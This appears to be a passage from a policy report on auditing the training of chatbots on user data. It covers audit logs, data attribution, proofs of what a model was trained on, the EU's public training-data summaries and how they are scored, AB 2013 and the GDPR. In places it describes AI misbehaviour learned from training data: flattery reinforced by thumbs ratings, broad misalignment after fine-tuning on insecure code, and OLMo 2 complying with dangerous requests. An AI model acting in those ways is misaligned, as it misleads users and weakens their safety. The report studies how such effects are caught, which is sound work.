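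There is some evidence that training a small model on a dataset can predict how the dataset will change a larger one. The effects that Ye and colleagues found in a 1.7-billion-parameter model mostly reappeared in one with 14 billion. Chen and colleagues found that the dataset affected the outcome more than the model or the type of misbehaviour did. If effects depend mainly on the data, reviewers can find them by training a small model on it first.

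But the effects that reviewers miss, which most need a trial, are the least likely to appear in other models. Of the datasets whose effect all three model auditors identified, 84% had the same effect on all five other models, compared with 53% of the datasets whose effect all three missed. Betley and colleagues found almost no broad misalignment in GPT-4o mini after training it on the insecure code, so reviewers relying on a trial of that smaller model would have cleared the dataset. Chen and colleagues also gave frontier models the results of training weaker models on the same data, but the frontier models' forecasts were still worse than those of the structured method, which had learned from training runs on other datasets and used no results from the dataset in question.

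Neither group tried the most promising version, a short training run on the model the developer intends to update. This would avoid having to carry results from one model to another, and would satisfy the shared-base condition for traits that pass through a model's own text. Two runs with different random starting points would be safer than one, because many effects failed to reappear when Ye and colleagues retrained.

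The trial needs a wide set of tests. In the sample of 540, 96% of the datasets caused at least one behaviour besides the one the researchers had aimed for, and they caused four others on average. Testing only for the feared behaviour would miss these. Even a wide set has the limits of any output test, such as difficulty catching rare faults. A trial on a small sample may also be too short for a weak tendency to show.

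For user data, the best trial would compare batches selected in different ways, such as rated conversations with and without those from people seeking emotional support. If the model became more flattering only when those conversations were included, the developer would know which selection rule to change before the main run. The developer would need records that keep the batches separate and show where each conversation came from.

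## What records would an audit of usage data need?

Suppose a chatbot has become more flattering since March, and an auditor has to find out which data, reward signal or weighting caused it and who approved the change. Tests can confirm and measure the flattery. To explain it, the auditor has to trace the released model back to the training run that produced it, the rewards and datasets in that run, the filters that selected the data, and the people who approved each of these. If the company did not record one of those links at the time, the auditor may have no way to recover it.

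*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) has the most detailed design for such records. It proposes a log, in date order, of both technical events, such as the start of a fine-tuning run, and decisions, such as an approval or a waiver. The log gives each decision's owner, reason and scope. For human feedback, the developer would log its source, the preference datasets and reward models built from it, and the training runs that used them.

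A hash chain makes tampering with a log visible. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes whenever the data change. The software calculates each entry's hash from its contents and the previous entry's hash, so altering entry 50 breaks the match with every entry after it. A company that controls the whole log could recalculate the rest of the chain, so Ojewale and colleagues suggest signatures and outside timestamping services, though neither can reveal an event that nobody logged.

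### One thumbs-down, from the chat to the released model

In March, the tenant with the broken boiler asks a chatbot whether she can stop paying rent. It warns her that she could be evicted, and she presses thumbs-down. The table shows a possible lineage record for that click, which is a log of each processing step between the click and the model trained on it. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Illustrative entry | What the auditor can learn |
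|---|---|---|
| Source | Consumer chat app; answer written by checkpoint 0212 | Which product and model produced the data |
| Date | 3 March | Which terms and system prompt applied |
| Consent state | Training setting off; used under the rule on ratings | Whether the company's terms allowed this use |
| Selection | Filter version 9, "rated conversations only" | Why this chat went in and others did not |
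| Batch | No. 412; 40,000 chats, half about personal problems | Who else's reactions shaped the model |
| Reward rule | Version 5; thumbs-down scores −1, weight 0.5 | What the click rewarded, and how strongly |
| Approval | A named manager raised the weight from 0.25 on 20 March; one written objection | Who decided, and what they had heard |
| Training run | Run 88, from 2 April, with reward model 14 | Which weights the click helped to change |
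| Release | Checkpoint 0422, to all users on 24 April | Who received the result, and when |

The consent field has to show which rule allowed the use, not just a yes or no, because at OpenAI rating a response can override a user's opt-out.

A single rating can't show whether training will encourage flattery, but a whole batch of ratings might. If answers that disagree with the user make up 20% of a batch but receive 60% of its thumbs-downs, training on that batch will probably discourage disagreement. An auditor with the conversations and ratings could calculate these shares in an afternoon.

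These records would take little storage. Most of the fields are the same for all 40,000 chats, so the developer needs to store them only once per batch. If each chat needed another 200 bytes for its own details, the details for a billion chats would take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

Even a complete record wouldn't establish the cause, because, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, an audit trail shows the order of events without showing that one led to another. The developer may also have changed the chatbot's memory that week, as OpenAI did in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. But the record would let the auditor test the suspicion by asking the developer to repeat run 88 with the weight back at 0.25.

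### Templates that already exist

Several existing documentation forms cover part of this record. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed that dataset creators answer standard questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Some of the questions suit usage data well. According to the summary in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), creators of datasets about people have to explain whether they got the data directly from those people or through others, and whether the people knew it was being collected.

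Datasheets describe a dataset but not what a training run later does with it, and dataset creators often leave the relevant sections blank. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that the documentation of public datasets was most complete on uses and motivation and least complete on collection and processing, which an auditor of usage data would need most.

Outsiders can fill some gaps in the records when the data are public. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traced the sources, licences and lineage of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets in 44 widely used collections. The method requires access to the datasets, so outsiders can't use it on a company's private chat logs.

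The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, developed an industry standard for data provenance that the standards body OASIS is now revising. Bobbit's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists its eight areas: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use, and restrictions. OASIS wants labels to go down to individual database columns, so a column of thumbs ratings could carry its own label. CMS Critic reports that the first full version also covered the consent wording shown to users, and cites an IBM case study in which the standard shortened the time needed to clear datasets for AI training. The next version was still a draft in May 2026, when OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened it to public review.

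The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering the auditor's questions. Its *Model Documentation Form* has a tick-box for "User data" among the sources of training data. Developers also describe how they selected the data, what the model is "designed to optimise for", and why they made their key design choices, with a recommended length of 200 words for the last answer. A developer could use that answer to explain why it doubled the weight on thumbs ratings, or could write only that it values human feedback.

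The public has no right to see the form, which is separate from the summary of training content that the AI Act requires developers to publish. Companies that build on the model receive the tick-box answer but not the descriptions of selection and optimisation. The EU's AI Office can get those descriptions on request, for its own work or for national authorities, and must keep them confidential. Developers must update the form for new versions of a model and keep old copies for ten years after the model reaches the market, under the rules reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*.

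The AI Act sets data rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 10* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026, lists what a developer's data practices must cover, including the data's origin and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. Developers must also examine the data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, and address their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A developer that trained on ratings would therefore have to decide what it takes a thumbs-up to mean, which none of the other templates requires. But Article 10, like Article 15(4), does not apply to most general chatbots.

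| Record | Marks data as coming from users | Covers what training rewarded | Identifies who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Yes | No | Only who collected the data |
| OASIS metadata | Through its source and privacy fields | No | Only who issued the dataset |
| Model Documentation Form | Yes, by tick-box | In general terms | No |
| Article 10 | Through origin and original purpose | Only assumptions about what the data measure | No |
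| Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail | Yes | If the developer adds the detail | Yes |

The last row is a research proposal with a small demonstration library. Its standard fields identify the person, dataset, model and deployment, but consent and reward weights would have to go into a free-text field or an extension.

### Tracing a habit back to examples

When the log leaves several possible causes, training data attribution can narrow them down. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines it as estimating how a model's output would change if someone removed or reweighted a training example.

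Many methods rely on gradients. The gradient of an example is a list with one number per weight in the model, which shows how the model's error on that example responds to each weight. Training moves the weights against the gradient. If *g*(*z*) is the gradient for a training example *z* and *g*(*q*) the gradient for the behaviour under investigation, one small training step of size η on *z* changes the model's error on *q* by about

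−η *g*(*q*) · *g*(*z*).

If a model has only two weights and *g*(*q*) for a flattering answer is (2, 1), an example with gradient (1, 1) gives a product of 3, so training on it makes the flattering answer more likely. An example with gradient (−1, 1) gives −1, so training on it makes the answer slightly less likely. Influence functions extend this method by also correcting for the curvature of the error. Other methods add up the products over checkpoints saved during training, so the developer must have kept those checkpoints as well as the examples.

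For a real model, each list can hold billions of numbers. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computing resources needed by compressing the gradients and choosing the more efficient of two exact ways to compute each comparison. Its software can collect gradients during an ordinary training run, including a reinforcement learning run. The paper scales several methods to models with 110 billion parameters on four H200 chips, but each speed test scored only 512 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 260,000 tokens. Cursor uses billions of tokens in one training cycle, and a single billion is about 3,800 times as many. More chips would help, and an auditor who already suspects batch 412 can start there.

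In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) came close to carrying out a full audit. They studied OLMo 2, an open model whose preference training used pairs of better and worse answers. The model had learned to comply with dangerous requests when the user added a harmless formatting instruction. Xiao and Aranguri compared the model's internal activity on these requests and on the training pairs, then ranked the pairs by similarity. Retraining without the top-ranked pairs cut the behaviour by 63%, and swapping which answer counted as better in those pairs cut it by 78%. Once trained, their method cost less than a tenth as much as gradient methods or asking a language model to judge the data. Nobody had planted the fault, which makes this stronger evidence than most. They could check whether those pairs were responsible only because they had the full dataset and could retrain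 the model.

Most tests of attribution are easier than that. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) planted bad examples in the training data of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, because nobody knows which examples in real data caused a given behavior. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which attribution estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the examples. Different methods can also give different results, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method suits their claim. An auditor can guard against this by choosing the method before seeing any results, then retraining to confirm the influence of the examples it ranks highest.

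Attribution can also miss a change in how much user ratings count, because it ranks individual examples. If a manager doubled the weight on approval, no single example would account for the resulting behavior, but the log of reward settings would show the change. When a reward model is trained on the ratings and then used to train the chatbot, the auditor has to trace a habit in two steps, from the chatbot to the reward model's scores and from those scores to the ratings.

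### Proving what a model was trained on

All of this assumes that the company's records are true. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) complained that developers tend to make general and unverifiable claims about training data, especially for fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. In Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, the remedy is for the developer to give an inspector its data, code and the checkpoints saved along the way. The inspector then runs several tests:

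- Retrain a few segments between checkpoints and see whether the results nearly match the saved weights.
- Look for temporary memorisation. A model fits the data it has just seen unusually well, so its error on a batch should drop, relative to its error on unseen text, at the checkpoint right after that batch.
- Check that the developer used a random seed and data order fixed in advance, which makes it much harder to invent a second dataset that leads to the same weights.

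The tests can add as little as 1.3% to the original computation. Choi and colleagues ran them on small models, such as GPT-2 and a Pythia model with a billion parameters, and do not claim that the tests are provably robust.

Small lies are hard to catch this way. If a developer faked 30 of 100 segments and the inspector retrained five at random, the chance of hitting a fake would be 84%. With one faked segment it would be 5%. The memorisation test takes little enough compute to run on every segment, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a dataset that differs from the reported one in only a few examples. That is a serious weakness for usage data, since a few hundred well-chosen examples can change a small model's behaviour. The inspector also has to see the private conversations and the weights.

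Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for that access, because they let one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. In ZkAudit, a system described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer commits to its dataset and weights, which fixes them without disclosing them. The developer also proves that the weights came from training on that data. An auditor can later request a calculation over the data, such as the share of chats whose users had opted out, and receive the answer with a proof that it is correct. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies such proofs to fine-tuning and links them to the data's provenance and to usage policies.

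The practical obstacle is the amount of computation required. Choi and colleagues rejected cryptographic proofs as impractically slow in 2023, and the June 2026 survey still describes work on proving training as beginning to formalise and prototype the idea. One of its examples, Confidential-PROFITT, proves that a developer met fairness constraints, but for decision trees, which are far simpler than language models. Attribution has been applied to models roughly a hundred times larger than the Pythia model in Choi and colleagues' tests, although attribution and proofs of training do different jobs.

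Proving that a model did *not* train on something is harder still, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists it as an open question. An outsider can try membership inference, which uses a model's responses to guess whether it was trained on a given text, but a guess couldn't assure the tenant that her deleted chat was left out of training.

### What removing the account link costs

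Anthropic detaches chats from user IDs before training. If a developer does this and keeps no record of which chats came from which user, a leak of the training data exposes users less. But if a user later asks for her chat to be deleted, the developer can't find it in the training data or show her that it has been removed. The record also matters for selecting data. InstructGPT's limit of 200 prompts per user requires knowing which prompts came from the same user, so a developer has to apply the limit before removing the IDs.

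Batch-level records are the easiest compromise. A record of the batch's size, mix, filters, reward rule and approver contains nothing about the tenant, and it gives an auditor most of what they need to explain a change in the model's behaviour. An auditor can't use it to confirm a deletion or check that her consent was valid. Small batches also protect privacy less, since a record of 20 chats from one town could identify people without naming them.

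To check consent, the auditor needs to see a few individual chats. If 1% of the chats in a batch had no valid consent, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. The developer could keep the table that links chats to accounts separate from the training data and open it only for audits and deletion requests. W3C's *Consent Records and Receipts as per ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 using DPV* describes a common format for consent records. A receipt in that format could include the chat's record number, so that the user would have the link without the training team having it.

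Ojewale and colleagues favour logging metadata over raw text and recording every time someone opens the log. For companies that won't share a log, they propose signed pointers. The company publishes a signed reference to an entry, with its hash and the model version, so outsiders can check, without reading the entry, that it exists and hasn't changed. This protects trade secrets as well as users, but nobody outside the company sees the content until an authorised auditor looks.

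It seems best to keep the batch record for as long as the model is in service and the account link for a much shorter time, although no one could verify deletion once the link expires. Retention periods already differ, since Anthropic's limit on chats is five years and the EU code's period for documentation is ten. An auditor in year seven could read how a company had described its data but could not examine the chats.

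### Who outside the company could check

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public data trust that would supply training data and inspect developers' records to verify how they used it. The trust would repeat parts of the training run and check that the starting weights were random, in case the developer had already trained the model on private data. This check doesn't work for a chatbot update, which starts from an already trained model. The inspector would also need records of how the base model was made, and possibly the same records for any older model that wrote the training examples. The proposal acknowledges that developers may not want to hand over weights and training records.

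Voluntary agreements have begun to give outsiders access to some of these records. OpenAI's agreements with its outside assessors can include access to training data, but access doesn't guarantee that anyone will look for a reward that favours flattery.

State law covers the training pipeline less directly. The transparency reports that California's SB 53 requires don't give outsiders access to training logs. An auditor who checks a developer against its own safety framework will look at usage data only where the framework mentions it. A new data source doesn't trigger OpenAI's framework, so a company with a similar one could pass such an audit without showing anyone how it chose user conversations for training. Anthropic's planned search of its development logs would give an auditor more to check.

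To cover usage data, an audit agreement would have to include the selection rules and the history of reward weights as well as the conversations. An auditor with only the conversations could read all 40,000 chats in batch 412 and never learn that someone had doubled their weight.

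## What do EU training-data summaries reveal about user data?

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market to publish a summary of each model's training content, even if the model is free and open-source. Anyone can read these summaries, whereas an auditor needs a company's permission to read its training logs. The summaries follow a template with a section on user data, so developers have to disclose for each model whether they trained on data from people's use of their products.

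The duty took effect for new models on 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and they may leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to find, as long as they explain each gap. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

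### Four questions and a comment box

The instructions for the form are in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). User data has its own section, 2.4, which consists of four questions and an optional comment box. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the company put that model on the EU market, answers them as follows:

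| Field in section 2.4 | OpenAI's answer for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Did data from users' interactions with the model train it? | No |
| Did data from interactions with the provider's other services or products train it? | Yes |
| General description of those services | Products "such as ChatGPT, and Codex", subject to users' settings and opt-outs |
| Types of data | Text, images, video and audio |
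| Optional comments | OpenAI filters the data to reduce personal information; link to user controls |

The section covers everything a provider collects through its services, including email and social media. It also covers every stage of training, so a developer must include chat ratings even if it used them only in post-training.

Beyond that, the Commission requires only what it calls "minimal information" on user data. Providers don't have to disclose how many conversations they used, when they collected them or how they chose them. The template is much stricter about web pages, requiring the names and behaviour of the provider's crawlers (programs that collect web pages), the collection period, and a list of the top 10% of domain names by volume of content.

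Section 2.4 leaves out some user data. Providers don't report data that a customer supplies to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose, so the section would probably not cover a version of Composer trained only for one bank. Live input, such as documents a chatbot looks up while answering, counts only if the model learns from it, so ChatGPT's memory feature is probably excluded when it only supplies old conversations as context.

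The Commission says it asked for so little to protect trade secrets, including the exact mix of data sources and how providers curate data and train their models. It also did not intend the summary to replace the information that companies already owe users under data protection law. Both reasons make sense, but neither explains why a developer should keep the collection period secret when its privacy policy already shows when it began training on chats.

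The only quantity on the form is total size, given as one of three broad ranges for each type of data. For text, OpenAI ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens". One billion tokens of chats would make up less than 0.01% of that and one trillion less than 10%, but OpenAI would have ticked the same range in either case. Providers may even leave changing datasets out of the estimate. Even an exact percentage would not help much, because a small amount of post-training data can have a large effect, as it did for InstructGPT.

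### Why OpenAI answered both "No" and "Yes"

OpenAI's two answers can both be true. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-6 Astra on the date of the summary, so there were no public conversations with it to train on. But people had been using older models in ChatGPT and Codex, and those conversations belong under the question about other services. If the tenant with the broken boiler asked GPT-5.6 for help with her letter in July 2026, OpenAI could have trained Astra on that chat and still correctly answered "No" to the question about the model itself.

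A reader who stopped at the "No" would wrongly conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on what people type into its models. The phrase "other services" can also mislead because it suggests something separate from the chatbot, such as email, when ChatGPT is the main place where the public uses Astra. The template separates conversations by the model that took part in them. Since developers release new models several times a year, the answer about a model's own conversations will start as "No" for nearly every new model. For a newly released model, the question about other services is therefore the informative one.

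OpenAI's description is less definite than the "Yes" before it. OpenAI writes that it "may use interactions to train our models, including GPT-6 Astra". The most likely explanation for "may" is that OpenAI includes a person's data only if their settings allow it. But the sentence doesn't indicate how many conversations OpenAI used, and "such as" leaves the list of products open. The list of data types is more definite, and shows that the user data included images, audio and video as well as text.

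The first answer could also go out of date. OpenAI applies the summary to Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", but it could train later releases on users' conversations with Astra, which would make the "No" wrong for those releases. A provider that trains a model on additional data must update the summary every six months if its content has changed, or sooner if the change is materially significant. Switching from "No" to "Yes" would seem to be a change, though a company might argue that it isn't materially significant because the form already names ChatGPT.

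A developer can change how it uses user data without changing its summary. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o illustrates this, although it came before the duty to publish summaries took effect. OpenAI was already training on its users' preferences, so section 2.4 would have contained a "Yes" before the update. Adding a reward signal based on thumbs ratings would not have changed any answer, because the form has no field for what training rewards. The form also doesn't distinguish between copying users' text, optimising for their approval and borrowing their prompts.

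The form also suits continuous training poorly. In another section, providers should indicate whether they continue to train the model on new data after the last collection date they give. That would be the most important line in a summary for Composer, if Cursor counts as the provider of a general-purpose model under the Commission's guidelines. At one every five hours, Cursor could release nearly 900 checkpoints between two six-monthly summary updates.

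### From five documents to eighty

Most large developers were late to publish. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), a study funded by Mozilla, describes a search in January 2026 that found only five documents. Four were summaries from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. The fifth was a Microsoft file for its Phi-4 model that resembled the template but didn't carry its title. The search found nothing from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

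Maynard, in *EU AI Act training transparency*, attributes such gaps mostly to timing, since models released before August 2025 have two extra years. Timing explains only part of the pattern. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* had already criticised OpenAI, Google and Mistral for releasing new models without summaries, although all three had signed the EU's Code of Practice. Open Future also warned in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that a company might present a new version as an update to an old model to claim the later deadline.

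More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab counted 39 summaries and judged that 20 models lacked one, excluding models with the 2027 deadline (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries as found and 46 as missing.

The Lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and at least one entry looks doubtful. The list includes a Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite model, but Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names what seems to be the same model as part of the Gemini 3 Pro family. The Lab also reports that summaries are hard to find. The Commission wants providers to publish them in a clearly visible place on their websites and wherever they distribute the model, but OpenAI's was on a general help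 page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

### How the Lab scores a summary

The researchers broke the template into 242 checks. They score each one 1, 0.5 or 0, weighted by importance. Checks on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards transparency, while those on accessibility and comprehension count towards usefulness, meaning whether someone could act on the information. The researchers drop checks that don't apply, convert the results to percentages and grade them from A+ to F. In the January study, one researcher scored each document and another verified the result.

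Fourteen of the 242 checks concern user data. The four about the description of the provider's services have a weight of 15 each. The others, such as whether the provider answered the yes-or-no questions, have weights between 1 and 5. Usefulness depends on only two checks, which cover whether the description is readable and whether it clearly identifies each service. A usefulness score of 50 can therefore mean a readable description that leaves the services unclear. For example, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gave OpenAI full marks for accessibility but zero for comprehension because the reader had to gather the description from several places.

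The table shows the scores for seven developers from the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*, which covers 64 summaries.

| Developer and model | User data: transparency | User data: usefulness | Whole summary: transparency, usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 74% | 50% | C+, D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | 45% | 50% | C, D+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 45% | 50% | C+, C |
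| Meta, Muse Spark | 86% | 100% | C, D+ |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | 72% | 50% | C, C |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | 100% | 100% | C, C |
| Microsoft, MAI Code 1 Flash | 100% | 100% | C+, C |

All seven received a usefulness score for this section, which suggests they all reported some user data. The Lab marked usefulness as not applicable for the four summaries it found in January, presumably because the developers had no services to describe. It did the same for DeepSeek-V4, which scored 100% for transparency.

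The scores for the user-data section measure how well a developer filled in a short form. The full marks for xAI and Microsoft show that the Lab found their descriptions complete and clear, but they are not evidence that either company used less user data than Anthropic did or chose it more carefully. A developer that answers "No" to both questions also scores well, and an outside assessor can check that answer only against other public documents. The Lab gave the user-data section of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 summary 100% for correctness without having access to OpenAI's training logs.

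Anthropic and Google each scored 45%. Under the scoring weights, a provider gets that score if it fills in every tick-box, earns no points for its description of services and leaves the optional comments blank. For Anthropic, this is consistent with the Lab's observation that the Claude Opus 5 summary lacks a list of services. A Claude user could learn more from Anthropic's help pages than from the summary.

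Google's summary says that it trains on data from users of its products, "such as user chats with Gemini Apps". It doesn't say which other products are involved, which matters because Google also runs a search engine, an email service and YouTube. In the template's field for the latest date of data collection, Google gives the model's knowledge cut-off, January 2025, and adds that it may update models afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro reached the EU market in November 2025. Someone who used Gemini in the summer of 2025 can't tell from the summary whether her chats were used to train the model.

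Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also lists "user interactions with the model" among the training data. OpenAI answered "No" to almost the same question, but the companies' practices may not differ. Google may be counting conversations with earlier Gemini models, or sessions with people who tested Gemini 3 Pro before its release. Readers can't safely compare the two answers without a shared definition of "the model".

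Google's single document also covers seven later models, from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The Commission allows one summary for several models only if their separate summaries would have identical content. Google built the later models on Gemini 3 Pro, so it could have trained them on users' conversations with Gemini 3 Pro after its release. If it did so for only some of the models, the shared summary would not show the difference. The Lab criticised this grouping and pointed out that Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family, and that these often differ in important ways.

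### California's AB 2013

California has a similar law, AB 2013, in force since January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. It applies to systems released since the start of 2022, so it covers older models sooner than the EU rule does.

In some ways AB 2013 suits usage data better than the EU template. Developers must describe how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose, when they collected the data and whether collection is continuing. They must also disclose whether the datasets contain personal information, and whether they cleaned or modified the data and why. A developer that trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have to give some purpose for the dataset containing them, though "improving helpfulness" might be enough.

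California also requires a new summary for a broader range of changes than the EU does. A developer must document a system again when it releases a substantial modification, which includes retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes how the system works or performs. An update that made a chatbot much more flattering could meet that definition within days, but might not change anything on the EU form.

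AB 2013 does not require developers to say separately whether data came from users of their products, so a company can disclose that a dataset includes personal information without mentioning chats. The EU form covers more directly whether a model was trained on user data such as ChatGPT conversations. AB 2013 also sets no fine of its own, and it requires only a "high-level" summary, which leaves developers wide discretion over detail.

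### Enforcement so far

The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, request corrections and impose fines. The AI Accountability Lab, citing a report by the news site Euractiv, says the AI Office is investigating compliance with the duty. The Lab does not report that any company has paid a fine.

Crawled websites would be an easier place for the AI Office to start than user data. The template explicitly requires providers to list the specific websites they crawled, but the Lab found in August that none had done so. OpenAI's summary for Astra gives only categories, such as academic repositories and government resources. A regulator can confirm that the list is missing by reading the form. Showing that "products such as ChatGPT, and Codex" is too vague a description of user data is harder, because the template requires only a general description.

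The Commission has also said that the AI Office, which will supervise compliance with this duty, won't check whether a provider used specific content. The Office therefore won't use the summary rules to find out whether the tenant's letter is in Astra's training data. It can request the model's confidential documentation, which has more detail on data selection, but the tenant can't.

### Could anyone use a summary to exercise a right?

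The Commission mainly wants the summaries to help people with legitimate interests exercise their rights under EU law. It expects copyright holders to benefit most, but it also mentions consumers and people whose personal data was used to train a model. Putting the information on scraped data and user data in one document is meant to make data protection rights easier to exercise.

The summaries reveal a little about user data. The Astra summary confirms that the model was trained on data from ChatGPT and Codex users, whereas OpenAI had not disclosed which of its products supplied usage data for its earlier model o3. The summary also links to the privacy settings. The tick-box is useful to a user who hadn't known that her chats could become training data, because she can then turn the setting off, ask OpenAI what it holds about her, or move to another service.

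She gains much less if she wants to act on data the company has already used. She can't tell whether her conversations were eligible without knowing the collection period, and a Gmail or YouTube user can't tell whether Google's summary concerns her without a complete list of services. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest connecting section 2.4 to the information that companies must give people under the EU's data protection law, such as the purpose and legal basis for using the data. This would add little work for providers, since they already have to supply that information.

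The law requires the summary to be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, so it would be unfair to fault it for omitting what safety review needs. The form has no field for the selection rules, reward weights, approvals or test results that a reviewer would need to explain a change in a chatbot's behaviour. A filter could greatly change the mix of conversations without changing any answer in section 2.4.

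The Commission hopes, however, that summaries will let researchers assess the "potential risks and harms associated with the data used". The section on synthetic data comes closest to doing this. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated training data for Astra, so a researcher who finds the same odd habit in Astra and GPT-5.5 has a documented way it could have passed from GPT-5.5 to Astra. The template also requires links to those models' own summaries where they exist, which would let readers check whether the older models had trained on users' conversations, but OpenAI gives only the models' names. For GPT-5.6, the Lab found a summary of the Luna version but none for Sol or Terra, and OpenAI doesn't specify which of the three generated Astra's training data.

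## How far do privacy regulators review training on user data?

The EU's public summaries reveal little about user data, but data protection regulators can demand a company's internal assessments and order it to stop using data. In the EU, they enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a legal justification, known as a lawful basis, for every use of personal data.

### What a data protection authority asks

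Europe's national privacy authorities coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). In September 2024 Ireland's authority asked the Board how the GDPR applies to AI models, and the Board replied with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

A company that trains on chats usually relies either on consent or on "legitimate interests", which doesn't require asking each user first. Legitimate interests involve a three-part test:

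1. The company's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a chatbot can qualify.
2. Training on the data must be necessary. If a less intrusive method would work as well, the company has to use it.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the company's interest.

If an authority applied this test to the case of the tenant who asked ChatGPT for a letter about her broken boiler, OpenAI's wish to improve its chatbot would probably pass the first part. Under the second, the authority could ask why the training data needed her address and why OpenAI needed so many conversations. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation supports both questions, since it limits a company to the personal data its purpose requires.

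The third part of the legitimate-interest test depends heavily on what the user could reasonably expect. The EDPB says that mentioning the training in a privacy policy isn't enough to show that users expected it. It also suggests asking whether a person's data would only tailor the service to that person or would change it for every customer. In a 2023 case about Meta, which the EDPB cites, the EU's Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could override users' interests, given the scale of Meta's processing, particularly when the user was a child.

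The company must explain the training in terms ordinary people can understand. Separately, if it relies on legitimate interests, people can object on grounds relating to their particular situation, and the company must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. ChatGPT users can turn off training without giving a reason. The EDPB treats an unconditional opt-out, offered before the processing starts, as an extra safeguard that can help a company pass the balancing test.

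The opinion does not analyse the stricter rules on sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, which matter a great deal for chat logs. It cites a court ruling that if a company collects data in bulk and can't separate sensitive from ordinary items when it collects them, a single sensitive item can bring the whole dataset under the GDPR's general prohibition on processing sensitive data, unless an exception applies.

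An authority may also ask whether the trained model holds personal data. The EDPB counts a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting a person's data from it, either directly or through queries, is insignificant. In the EDPB's view, if a company trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect the model's later operation. Tendencies that a model learns from users' ratings, such as flattering them, are not personal data, so the model could pass this test and keep them all.

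The balancing test is the closest privacy regulators come to reviewing how a model behaves. Authorities can weigh the further consequences of processing, and the EDPB's examples include models that recommend inappropriate content to vulnerable people and AI agents that manipulate. An authority could therefore ask how training on thumbs-up ratings might affect users in distress. In its opinion, the EDPB gives no way to measure this and asks only whether companies have taken steps against misuse.

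If an authority finds a breach, it can impose a fine, restrict the processing or order the company to erase part of a dataset. Where that isn't possible, it can order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. It may also consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The proposed safeguards included an unconditional right to object, data minimisation and protection against leaks from the model. The change would make companies more certain of their lawful basis, but none of these safeguards requires anyone to examine what a model learns.

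### Iruda and the messages from other apps

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission dealt with these questions earlier than most regulators. The start-up Scatter Lab had released Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month. Users complained of racist, homophobic and ableist language, and the commission opened an investigation on 12 January 2021, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*.

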